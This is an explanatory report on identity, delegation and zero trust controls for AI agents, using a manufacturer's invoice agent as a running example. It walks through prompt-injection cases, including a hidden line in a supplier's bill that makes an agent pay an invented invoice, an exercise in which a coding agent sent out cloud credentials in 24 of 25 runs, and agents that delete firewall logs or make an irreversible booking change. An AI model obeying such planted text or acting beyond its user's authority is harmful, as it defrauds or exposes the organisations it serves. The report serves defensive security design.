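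A hypothetical scenario in the guidance closely resembles the manufacturer's plan. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at installation. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent relies on, then uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. The agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority acts for someone who lacks it.

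In another scenario, an agent installs security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nothing checks whether the person asking is allowed to do so. This is the manipulation problem Rose and colleagues describe, arising from an ordinary office request. A per-request check would prevent the deletion only if it covered the person as well as the agent.

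The agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers doesn't really qualify, at least if the agent can send the money itself. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which implies that some agents will at least propose them. The manufacturer could reasonably start with an agent that matches bills to orders and drafts payments, with an employee approving each one.

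Low-risk tasks can go wrong too. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo. The booking system could have refused both actions if it had checked that customers changed only their own bookings and stayed within the permitted dates.

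For agents that defend computer networks, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises explicit limits on what they may plan and do, live monitoring, and ways for people to stop them partway through a task and reverse their actions where necessary. These measures go well beyond the retuning that NIST suggested in 2020, and they are better suited to handling an agent that makes a new kind of mistake.

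The advice is not binding in any of the five countries. It refers readers to a British code of practice on AI security and a baseline standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

### Duties that an auditor could test

The only clear, dated and testable duty that the civilian mandates set for software callers is to encrypt their traffic. An auditor can send an unencrypted request and see whether the service refuses it, but this test does not verify the caller's identity. The military program comes closer to requiring checks on software callers, because the NSA's guidelines name non-person entities and the activities have a deadline. The program's value will depend on whether assessors test those checks on software or accept a document describing them.

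It would not be difficult to write stricter duties. Several of the five countries' recommendations translate directly into tests, which the manufacturer could run on its own AI agent:

| Recommendation | Test | Result if the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse agents missing from the registry | Remove the agent's entry and request a payment | Refused |
| Give each agent its own keys | Search for two agents that use the same key | None found |
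| Check every request | Lower the limit to $5,000 during a session, then request $9,000 | Refused |
| Require fresh proof for privileged calls | Send a copy of yesterday's proof | Refused |
| Stop agents changing their own privileges | Have the agent try to raise its limit | Refused |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Request a large payment without approval | Held for an employee |

A government could attach a date and a pass mark to each row. It would also have to set limits the guidance leaves open, such as how old a proof may be and how quickly a removed agent must lose access. Without these limits, an agency that took a day to cut off an agent could still claim to have a working registry.

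An auditor would also need a list of the programs and agents to test. At the departments that GAO told to finish identifying their actors, an auditor would miss the unlisted programs and agents, which probably include forgotten service accounts.

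## What does a verified identity say about an AI agent?

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the invoice service with an AI agent and changes nothing else. The agent runs on the same finance server, engineers have reviewed its code, and its certificate has the same SPIFFE name. The payments service can verify that certificate as well as before, but verification is now a much weaker basis for predicting which requests will follow.

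The agent's code is mostly a loop. It sends the model a system prompt (the manufacturer's standing instructions), the employee's task and the text of a bill. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to create a payment. The code carries out the call, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. A reviewer can learn from this code that the agent is able to create payments, but not when it will create one.

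### Why the same checks reveal less

The argument has five steps:

1. A verified identity establishes which program is calling, and code provenance establishes which reviewed source code it came from.
2. For the old invoice service, the code narrows down behavior. A reviewer can find the line that creates a payment and confirm that the program reaches it only after a bill matches a purchase order.
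3. For the agent, the model makes that decision. Its choice depends on the system prompt, the documents it reads and any memory it keeps from earlier tasks.
4. Outsiders write some of that text, including every supplier who sends a bill.
5. Two agents with the same identity, machine and code can therefore behave very differently, and an outsider can influence the difference.

Hostile input can also take over ordinary services, as when a criminal sends the invoice service a bill that exploits a flaw in its PDF library. The worst case is then the same for both programs, and the $10,000 limit restricts both equally.

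Taking over the agent is different in kind from taking over the service. A criminal needs a programming mistake to take over the service, and the manufacturer can fix that mistake by updating the library. To take over the agent, the criminal needs only text that the model will act on, and acting on text is the agent's job. Databases once had a similar weakness, because a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. Willison, who blogs about language models, describes 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models could not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input, even when labels marked which was which. Developers can train a model to resist such attacks more often, but they can't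 point to a line of code that rules them out.

AI agents differ from human clerks mostly in degree. A clerk with a valid login can also fall for a fake bill, and companies can't review a clerk's judgment as they would source code. They still give clerks authority, with spending limits and second signatures. But an agent can process bills all night, faster than any clerk. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a bill that misleads one company's agent may mislead thousands of others, whereas clerks' weaknesses vary.

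Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, contrasts a service that makes calls according to its code with an agent whose behavior even its developers can't fully predict. The newsletter is right about prediction, but a verified identity is still useful. To limit what an agent may do, trace its payments and block it, the manufacturer needs to know which agent is calling.

### The confused deputy

The purchasing agent in the five countries' guidance was a confused deputy, because it used its authority for someone who had none. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told it to save output to a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

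The manufacturer's agent could become a confused deputy like this:

1. An approved supplier, who cannot call the payments service, emails a bill with a hidden line that tells the agent to pay a second, invented bill of $9,400.
2. An employee asks the agent to handle the day's bills. The model treats the hidden line as part of the task.
3. The agent requests the second payment, using its own certificate.
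4. The payments service confirms that the caller is the agent, that the supplier is on the approved list and that the amount is below $10,000. It pays.

Every check in step 4 gives the correct answer, but none of them establishes where the instruction came from. Hardy's compiler could in principle have checked whether its user was allowed to write to the billing file. But the hidden line has no separate user whose permissions could be checked, and the employee did ask the agent to handle that bill.

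### Twenty-four runs out of 25

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related problem from a controlled exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, the agent sent the credentials 24 times.

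The figure measures how reliably one well-written prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails or how well other prompts would work. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script, so the result doesn't show that agents are easier to fool than people.

The case is still strong evidence that identity checks alone are not enough. The employee and the agent were both genuine, and the employee had started the task, so verifying all of that would have stopped nothing. One run with the same prompt ended differently, so even the exact prompt did not fully determine the outcome. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and outside addresses the agent could reach would have worked.

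Some of the company's internal agents could also have picked up the prompt, because staff posted it for discussion in an internal chat that those agents read. After someone pointed this out, the team added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### How often prompt injection works

In the exercise, the harmful instructions came from the user. When they come from a document or website, recent models resist them far more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to such indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's automated tests, which means about one attack in 480 still worked.

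Attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The tests differ too much to rank the two companies' models.

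A certificate that named an agent's model would not show how well the agent resists attack in a particular job, because the setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

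Suppose each hostile bill has the 0.21% chance of success implied by OpenAI's automated tests, and each attempt is independent. A criminal would have to send one company about 330 bills for an even chance of success, and its accounts department might notice. But if the criminal sent one bill to each of 10,000 companies with similar agents, about 21 agents would be expected to obey. Real bills may be more or less effective than the test attacks. The manufacturer's approved-supplier rule would still block a payment to a stranger, even if the agent obeyed the bill.

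### What could be attested besides code

The manufacturer could extend attestation to the other things that shape the agent's behavior, and SPIRE already supports part of this. If the manufacturer packages the system prompt, the tool list and the name of the model in the agent's container image, the image digest covers all three, so an agent that starts from an image with an altered prompt gets no certificate.

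The model's name is weak evidence of which model an agent uses, because many agents call a model on its developer's servers. The digest would show which model the agent requests, but not which one produces the reply. To show that, the developer would have to sign each reply with the model's name and a fixed version, because models can change under the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

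| Item attested | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model produced the reply | How that model responds to new hostile text |
| System prompt | Which instructions the manufacturer gave | Whether the model follows them |
| Tool list | Which tools the agent can call | What it will use them for |
| Memory | That nobody has changed it since a certain time | Whether it already contained harmful text |

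Knowing the model and the prompt would still be useful. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project management software. It made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. These are the shares of bad outcomes:

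| Model and prompt | Any bad outcome | Unauthorized transactions | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 18.8% | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 8.0% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no policy | 3.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with policy | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

In tests for unauthorized transactions, the worst combination of model and prompt failed almost nine times as often as the best. A payments service that could verify both might reasonably refuse the older model without the policy. But the best combination still failed in 4.3% of these difficult tests, and the policy did not reduce data exfiltration by the newer model. Attesting the model and prompt would let the service estimate the agent's behavior statistically, whereas reviewing the old service's code could establish that it never paid an unmatched bill unless someone exploited a flaw.

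The tool list is the most valuable item because it sets a firm limit. An agent with no tool for changing suppliers' bank details can't change them, even if a bill contains instructions to do so, unless another of its tools provides a way. But Anthropic warns that a tool on somebody else's server can change after the manufacturer has approved it. A trustworthy tool can also deliver harmful text. For example, a connector to GitHub, a code-sharing site, may pass every malware check and still load a file with hidden instructions.

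Memory is difficult to attest because it is supposed to change as the agent works. If the agent saves a note that a certain supplier's bills don't need matching, it reloads that note every time it starts. A signature could show which agent wrote the note, but not whether the agent wrote it because of a bill containing malicious instructions.

### Attesting behavior instead

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose checking an agent's actions against what its task allows. They studied scientific computing centers, where many researchers share machines and storage. An agent there typically has its user's login and can read the files of all that user's projects. An attacker who plants instructions in a shared data file can turn the agent against its user without stealing a password. The agent can then send out data through the encrypted connection it already uses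 to reach its model. Li and colleagues call such an agent a "hijacked authorized agent". The attack has the same structure as the confused deputy problem.

The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes that its job requires. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed report every second to a verifier, which compares it with the profile. The tests covered four kinds of attack: through shared files, through a temporary folder on a shared machine, through a compromised tool, and through two agents passing data between them. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. It raised no alarms over 42 harmless actions in six workflows.

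The test was small, and the researchers built both the attacks and the defense. It shows that a correctly authenticated agent can act outside its task, but not how often this happens. Before detection, the agents had sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, and 50 bytes is enough for a password. Half a second may also be enough to make a payment.

The larger limitation is that AEGIS can't flag an action that the profile permits, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A profile for the manufacturer's agent would have to permit payments to approved suppliers, so it would also permit the $9,400 payment for the bill that nobody owes.

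### Do the principles need a new shape?

Some security specialists think existing zero trust controls are enough if organizations apply them fully. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, applies established zero trust principles to agents and says security teams can do this with tools they already have. OpenAI takes a middle position in a paper for businesses, saying that the underlying concepts are familiar but many of the frameworks and protocols are being extended for agents.

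Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026), which introduced a guide for businesses, argues that zero trust principles "need new shape". It recommends cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task, protection for agents' memory, and defenses that work as fast as automated attackers. It also warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

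The first two requests are ordinary zero trust, applied strictly. Protecting memory from hostile text goes further, and so does "least agency", an idea in the guide that the security organization OWASP has also promoted. Least privilege limits what a program can reach, and least agency also limits how much it can decide. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to OWASP's group on agents, describes a database tool that accepts only preset queries rather than any command. Likewise, the manufacturer could replace a tool that pays any amount to any approved supplier with one that accepts only a bill number, and only if ordinary software has already matched that bill to an order. The hidden line could not then trigger a payment, because no order exists for the second bill.

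This supports the view that existing controls can be enough, since the narrower tool is just a stricter permission. But it works by taking the payment decision away from the agent. An agent that also settles disputed bills or tracks down missing orders needs more freedom, so existing controls leave a larger gap. Applying those controls fully is also hard, and few organizations have managed it even for people and ordinary software.

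The sharpest criticism of the guide is about its scholarship. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a longtime writer on zero trust, calls the guide a commercial because it names no authors, cites no sources and attaches tips about Claude Code to well-known practices. According to the essay, the guide's history of zero trust skips from a 1994 doctoral thesis to NIST's 2020 document, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The essay also says the guide gives all federal agencies a 2027 deadline that applies only to the military. It still calls the security content competent, and argues that zero trust didn't need to be rewritten for agents.

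The guide's missing sources are a good reason to distrust its history and to look for evidence elsewhere. They weaken its warning about legitimate permissions only slightly, because the February exercise and the injection tests independently support that warning.

The essay also praises the guide's question of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious, which Sean Connelly, a co-author of NIST's 2020 document, had singled out. Connelly argues that automated attackers can keep trying until they get past a tedious control. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* replies that running a model costs money, so attackers' agents have budgets too. That expense may deter a long automated break-in, but a criminal can write one hostile bill and email it to 10,000 companies for almost nothing.

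## Whose authority does an agent's request carry?

Ana, who works in accounts, asks the manufacturer's agent to handle the day's bills. When the agent sends a payment request, the payments service can apply Ana's permissions, the agent's, or both, depending on how the request identifies them.

Suppose Ana is allowed to pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 and to read payroll records. The agent she uses is allowed to pay them up to $10,000, because it also works for colleagues with higher limits, but it has no access to payroll records.

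### Three designs for one payment

The simplest design gives the agent Ana's own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation because the payments service can't tell the agent from Ana. If the token covers everything Ana can do, a hidden instruction in a bill could make the agent open payroll records, and the log would show that Ana opened them. The security team also can't cancel the agent's access without cancelling Ana's token.

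Alternatively, the agent can use only its own certificate. The log then names the agent, and the security team can block it while Ana keeps working. But Ana could ask the agent to make a $9,000 payment that she isn't allowed to make herself. The insider in the five countries' guidance used the same weakness to get firewall logs deleted. The log also doesn't show who asked for the payment, and if the manufacturer dismisses Ana, the agent can continue with tasks she gave it.

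In the last design, called delegation, the request names both Ana and the agent. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends that each tool allow only actions that both Ana and the agent are permitted to take. Google's end-user context tickets work on a similar principle.

| | Ana's token | Agent's identity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
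| Can read payroll | Yes | No | No |
| Name in the log | Ana | The agent | Ana and the agent |
| How to stop the agent | Cancel Ana's token | Block the agent | Block the agent |
| If Ana's account is disabled | The agent stops when her token does | The agent continues | The agent can get no new tokens for her |

Delegation prevents Ana from gaining extra authority through the agent, and it prevents whoever wrote the bill from using Ana's unrelated permissions. It does not stop prompt injection, because the bill's writer can still hide a line in it requesting a payment that Ana and the agent are both allowed to make.

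Many organizations use something weaker than any of these designs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% used shared API keys. With a shared key, the log may not even show which agent made a payment. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a common setup in which agents log in with a fixed identifier and secret, and their tool calls carry no information about the user.

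### Exchanging Ana's token for a narrower one

OAuth lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without giving it their passwords. An authorization server issues the tokens. Under RFC 8693, a program can trade one token for another that is better suited to its next call:

1. Ana logs in and approves the agent's access. The agent receives a token with Ana as its subject.
2. The agent's code sends this token to the authorization server, along with a credential of its own, called the actor token. It states which service it wants to call and what permission it needs.
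3. The server authenticates the agent, verifies both tokens, and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Ana's token can include a `may_act` field that names the agents allowed to do so.
4. If the answer is yes, the server issues a new token for the payments service.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its payment request. The payments service verifies the token, then checks the permissions of both Ana and the agent.

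The new token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.factory.example",
  "sub": "ana@factory.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://factory.example/finance/invoice-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://payments.factory.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the manufacturer's authorization server. The subject (`sub`) is Ana, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The scope lets the agent create payments but not delete them or read payroll. It doesn't limit which bill the agent may pay, so the payments service needs separate rules for that. The expiry time (`exp`), counted in seconds from the start of 1970, is 9:05 a.m. UTC on December 1, 2026.

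The standard makes the actor token optional and lets the server decide whether to name both parties. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a program sends only the user's token and gets back an impersonation token. The manufacturer therefore has to configure its server to require delegation.

Asking for several permissions at once can also give an agent more access than it needs. If the agent makes one request for "read" and "write" that names the supplier database and the payments service, both permissions apply to both services. The agent may only need to read supplier records and write payments, but the resulting token could also let it change a supplier's bank details. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

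The exchange does not cancel Ana's original token or tie the new one to it. If the security team disables her account at 9:01, the payment token works until 9:05 unless the payments service receives a revocation notice. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new tokens for overnight work while Ana is away. The security team has to cancel the refresh token too when it disables her account.

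Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, add two rules that matter for payments. The language model must never receive the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make it reveal them. The authorization server must also obtain approval itself, for example through a notification on Ana's phone, because a click on "approve" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't answer such notifications fast enough to keep up with autonomous agents. But the manufacturer makes only about 40 payments a day, so Ana could probably approve the large ones.

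### A chain of three agents

Suppose the manufacturer splits the job. An accounts agent handles Ana's request and asks a matching agent to compare bills with purchase orders. One order is missing, so the matching agent asks an archive agent to find it. Each agent should pass on only part of its own authority:

| Agent | Permissions | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | Read bills and orders, create payments | 30 minutes |
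| Matching agent | Read bills and orders | 10 minutes |
| Archive agent | Read one supplier's orders | 2 minutes |

If an old order contains a hidden instruction, the archive agent might leak that supplier's orders, but it has no authority to pay anyone. RFC 8693 lets the authorization server choose the permissions, so the manufacturer must set a policy that never gives an agent more permissions than the previous agent had.

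The standard can record this chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. When the archive agent calls the order archive, its token can include these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@factory.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://factory.example/archive-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://factory.example/matching-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "spiffe://factory.example/accounts-agent"
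      }
    }
  }
}
```

The order archive may use Ana's identity and the archive agent's to decide whether to allow the request. Jones and colleagues treat the identities of the other two agents as information only, so a rule such as "refuse any request that passed through the matching agent" would violate their standard.

The record can disappear in several places:

- The matching agent forwards the token it received instead of exchanging it, so the next service never learns that the matching agent took part. Kasselman and colleagues advise tools against forwarding tokens in this way.
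- The matching agent calls the archive agent with a fixed API key, which removes Ana and the accounts agent from the record.
- The authorization server issues a token that names only the current agent, or only Ana.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for keeping an intact record of the agents that handled a request. In the simpler version, everyone relies on the authorization server to report the chain correctly. In the stricter version, each agent also signs its step, so later participants have evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the server. Both versions can hide earlier agents from the recipient, which might suit a bank that doesn't want every system to see how it processes a wire transfer.

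Even a complete chain shows only who passed the task along. The matching agent could have misread the accounts agent's request, or followed an instruction written in a bill, and its signature would still be valid.

### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft that many businesses use on their websites. Customers connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where they keep sales and customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders accessed Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

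From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). On August 20, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift, which would invalidate the old tokens, but its alert did not mention a theft (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the thieves also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections, and that Google advised customers to treat those tokens as compromised.

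The stolen tokens were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the thieves didn't need to trick the chatbot or exploit a flaw in Salesforce, and Google found no such flaw. Recording both the customer and Drift in each token would not have stopped the thefts, because a copied token contains the same names as the original. Short token lifetimes would have helped less than one might expect, because the thieves also took refresh tokens. Narrower permissions would at least have limited the data each token could access.

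A token bound to a key, such as SPIFFE's WIT-SVID, is much harder to misuse, because the caller must also prove that it holds the private key, and someone who has copied only the token can't do that. Kasselman and colleagues describe a short-lived proof that the agent signs for one message. The proof names the intended recipient and can include a hash of another token, which ties the proof to that token.

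This protection depends on where the private key is stored. If Salesloft had stored keys beside the tokens, the intruders could have taken both. A security chip can prevent the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the running agent can still use the chip to sign requests.

A transaction token protects against a different kind of theft. The payments service may consist of several programs, such as a ledger and a bank connector. If they pass the agent's access token among themselves, a copy could end up in a log file, and a thief could use it to start a larger payment. To prevent this, the payments service can exchange the access token for a transaction token that contains the amount ($4,200) and a unique transaction number. The programs then reject that token for any other payment or amount.

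The transaction token would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who had the tokens used to start new transactions. It also can't correct an agent's request for the wrong payment, because the payments service would bind the token to the wrong amount.

### Standards and products in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now the most common way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases access on OAuth 2.1 but makes authorization optional.

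When a tool server uses these rules, the agent's software must send a token with every web request. The server must refuse tokens issued for other services and must not pass the agent's token to another service. If the manufacturer's archive tool needs data from the supplier database, it therefore has to get a separate token. According to the security considerations in Model Context Protocol (2026), binding a token to one service works only if the authorization server supports it.

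The MCP rules have two weaknesses for payments. They use bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it. They also let an agent's authority grow during a task. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the agent's software asks for a new token that combines the missing permission with those it requested earlier. An agent that began by reading bills and later had to create a payment would then have both permissions in one token. This is convenient, but it gives the agent more authority than each step needs. The authorization server can refuse the larger request.

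Servers can also omit optional authorization. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required authentication. The scan predates the July 2026 revision, which still doesn't require authentication.

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has the broadest industry backing at the IETF, with authors from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI, Okta and other companies. Under the proposal, an agent is a workload with exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID, and OAuth carries the user's permission. Audit records must include the agent, the user if there is one, the tool, the action, the decision and the time. The working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by September 2026, according to its status page. Adoption means the group will work on the draft, and the details may still change.

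Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to identify the actor across several types of token, which existing standards lack. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut) adds information about agents to transaction tokens. Otsuka and colleagues find that authentication is the most mature part of the field, but that no deployed standard verifies a delegation chain of several steps.

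Vendors already offer products for agent identity and delegation, before the drafts are final. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, list Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the platforms companies can use to identify agents and manage them over their lifetime. They caution that such technology can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* documents a product that issues delegated tokens through RFC 8693 and can add SPIFFE credentials. But Otsuka and colleagues warn that these products use incompatible credentials and delegation rules, so a company with agents on two platforms may have to translate between them.

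Red Hat engineers have built a working version from open-source parts. In *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents*, Anni (2026) uses SPIFFE to identify services and signed tokens to identify the user. A sidecar intercepts requests to the agent and performs the token exchange. Anni doesn't register users in SPIRE because they log in and out constantly, and SPIRE is meant for long-running programs.

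Block, the payments company that runs SPIRE in production, describes its use of the delegation design in *Who's Asking?*. The service that receives a request can identify both the user and the software acting for that user. Block's engineers apply this design to ordinary calls between services as well as to AI agents.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash argues that SPIFFE and OAuth are the wrong foundation for agents that create other agents, and proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) instead. According to Prakash, SPIFFE needs dedicated servers, issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents, and cannot connect an agent's identity in MCP with its identity in A2A, a protocol that agents use to talk to one another.

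The first criticism is fair for a small company, although a large one can run those servers, as Uber does. The paper includes no measurement of SPIRE to support the second. SPIRE has a more basic problem with short-lived helpers. It identifies processes, but a helper agent may just be another conversation with the model inside an existing process, in which case SPIRE would give the helper and its parent the same name.

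OAuth token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested `act` fields, so Prakash's claim that it leaves no record is too strong. The better objection to OAuth is that an agent must contact the authorization server each time it gives a helper less authority than it has itself.

With AIP, the agent can do this by itself. The token is a chain of signed blocks:

1. A person or their system signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations.
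2. Each agent that delegates adds a block, which names the next agent, states the purpose and narrows the permissions. A service rejects the token if a later block tries to widen them.
3. The last agent can add a block that records the result and the cost.

In the paper's example, the first agent may use any tool and spend up to $5. It lets a research agent search, browse and spend up to 50 cents, and the research agent lets a short-lived helper search and spend up to 10 cents. The helper's public key serves as its name, so nobody has to register the helper.

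The spending ceiling applies to each payment separately, because services don't add up what an agent has already spent. If the manufacturer set a $10,000 ceiling in a token, an agent could make repeated payments of up to $10,000 each unless the payments service kept its own total.

AIP is fast enough for practical use. Each delegation adds 340–380 bytes, and a service can verify a chain of five in under a millisecond. Over a local web connection, AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call.

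The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. They included forged and expired tokens but no prompt injections. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six and missed the two that broke AIP's own rules, which limit the number of delegations and require a stated purpose. Prakash acknowledges that an agent misusing permissions it really has would pass every check.

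AIP has not been used in production, and its first version has no working revocation system, so it relies on tokens that expire within an hour. The manufacturer has few agents and would do better with token exchange, because its authorization server can refuse a delegation as soon as something looks wrong.

### Should an agent have an identity of its own?

NIST's cybersecurity center asked the public a version of this question in 2026, and specialists still disagree. One view is that an agent is a tool, like a browser, and should act under its user's identity. The manufacturer then has no new accounts to manage, the agent can never do more than Ana can, and a person stays responsible for each payment. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* accepts that acting for the user through OAuth works well for a personal assistant, whose tasks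 have a clear beginning and end and a person in control.

But the company, which sells security products, argues that agents in a large business need their own identities, because OAuth grants permission without establishing what the agent is. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, also want agents to have independent identities. If an agent has its own identity, the manufacturer can block it when it is faulty without locking out everybody who uses it, set limits on it that don't apply to people, and find every payment it made, whichever employee it was acting for.

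It is harder to decide how finely to divide those identities. *Agent Identity and Access Management* argues that sharing one SPIFFE name among all copies of a program works for identical services but not for agents. If each task had its own identity, the manufacturer could block just the copy that had read a malicious bill, but it would have to issue and retire many more names.

In a May 2026 post, Anni argues that an agent should act for a user by delegation rather than impersonation. Delegation gives each side most of what it wants as long as a person has asked for the work, but the disagreement matters more when nobody has. For an agent that operates independently, Raut makes the agent itself the subject of the token. This correctly identifies who is acting, but leaves no employee's permissions to limit the agent.

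The manufacturer will face this choice with bills that arrive overnight. It could give the agent a refresh token from Ana, but then the log would attribute to her payments she never saw. It would be safer to let the agent match bills and draft payments under its own identity, and require a fresh token from Ana in the morning before the agent can send money.

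## What can be checked in an agent's request besides identity?

Ana's token identifies who wants the payment and which agent is requesting it, but not whether anybody owes the money. A decision point can also check what the tool call would do, whether it fits the task Ana set, where its values came from, and what the agent did earlier in the same run. These checks get harder in that order, and a rule based on any one of them lets some harmful requests through.

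| What the rule examines | Rule for the invoice agent | Who has to write it | A harmful request that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Create payments only, to suppliers on file, up to Ana's $5,000 limit | The finance director | $4,700 to a supplier on file for an invented bill |
| Task | For "pay the Acme bill": one payment, to Acme, for the amount on its bill | A language model, because every task needs its own rule | After "handle the day's bills", a payment that a hidden line requests |
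| Origin of the data | Take the bank account from the supplier record, never from a bill | The administrator who decides which sources to trust | $4,900 on a bill that should say $4,200 |
| Earlier calls | Pay one supplier no more than $5,000 a day in total | The finance director, with engineers to keep the running total | One false payment a week |

### Rules on actions and arguments

Argument rules can set limits that ordinary role permissions can't. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, where a role can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running but can't stop the agent from setting the number to zero, which shuts the program down. An argument rule can block that request because it checks the number.

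These rules also work when an attack looks like an ordinary request. Kodathala tested 15 models with eight attacks adapted from a published record of incidents with real agents. The models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. A content classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the eight. The attacks asked politely for unauthorized actions, and a request to delete a file reads the same whether it comes from the file's owner or a stranger.

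With Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, no attack reached a tool. That result means little by itself, because the test treated every caller as a non-owner and the policy denied non-owners all the tools the attacks needed, as Kodathala acknowledges. The banking tasks are more informative. They come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark by other researchers that plants prompt injections in an agent's everyday work. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway. With it, the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The manufacturer would have the same problem with each new supplier until somebody put the supplier on file.

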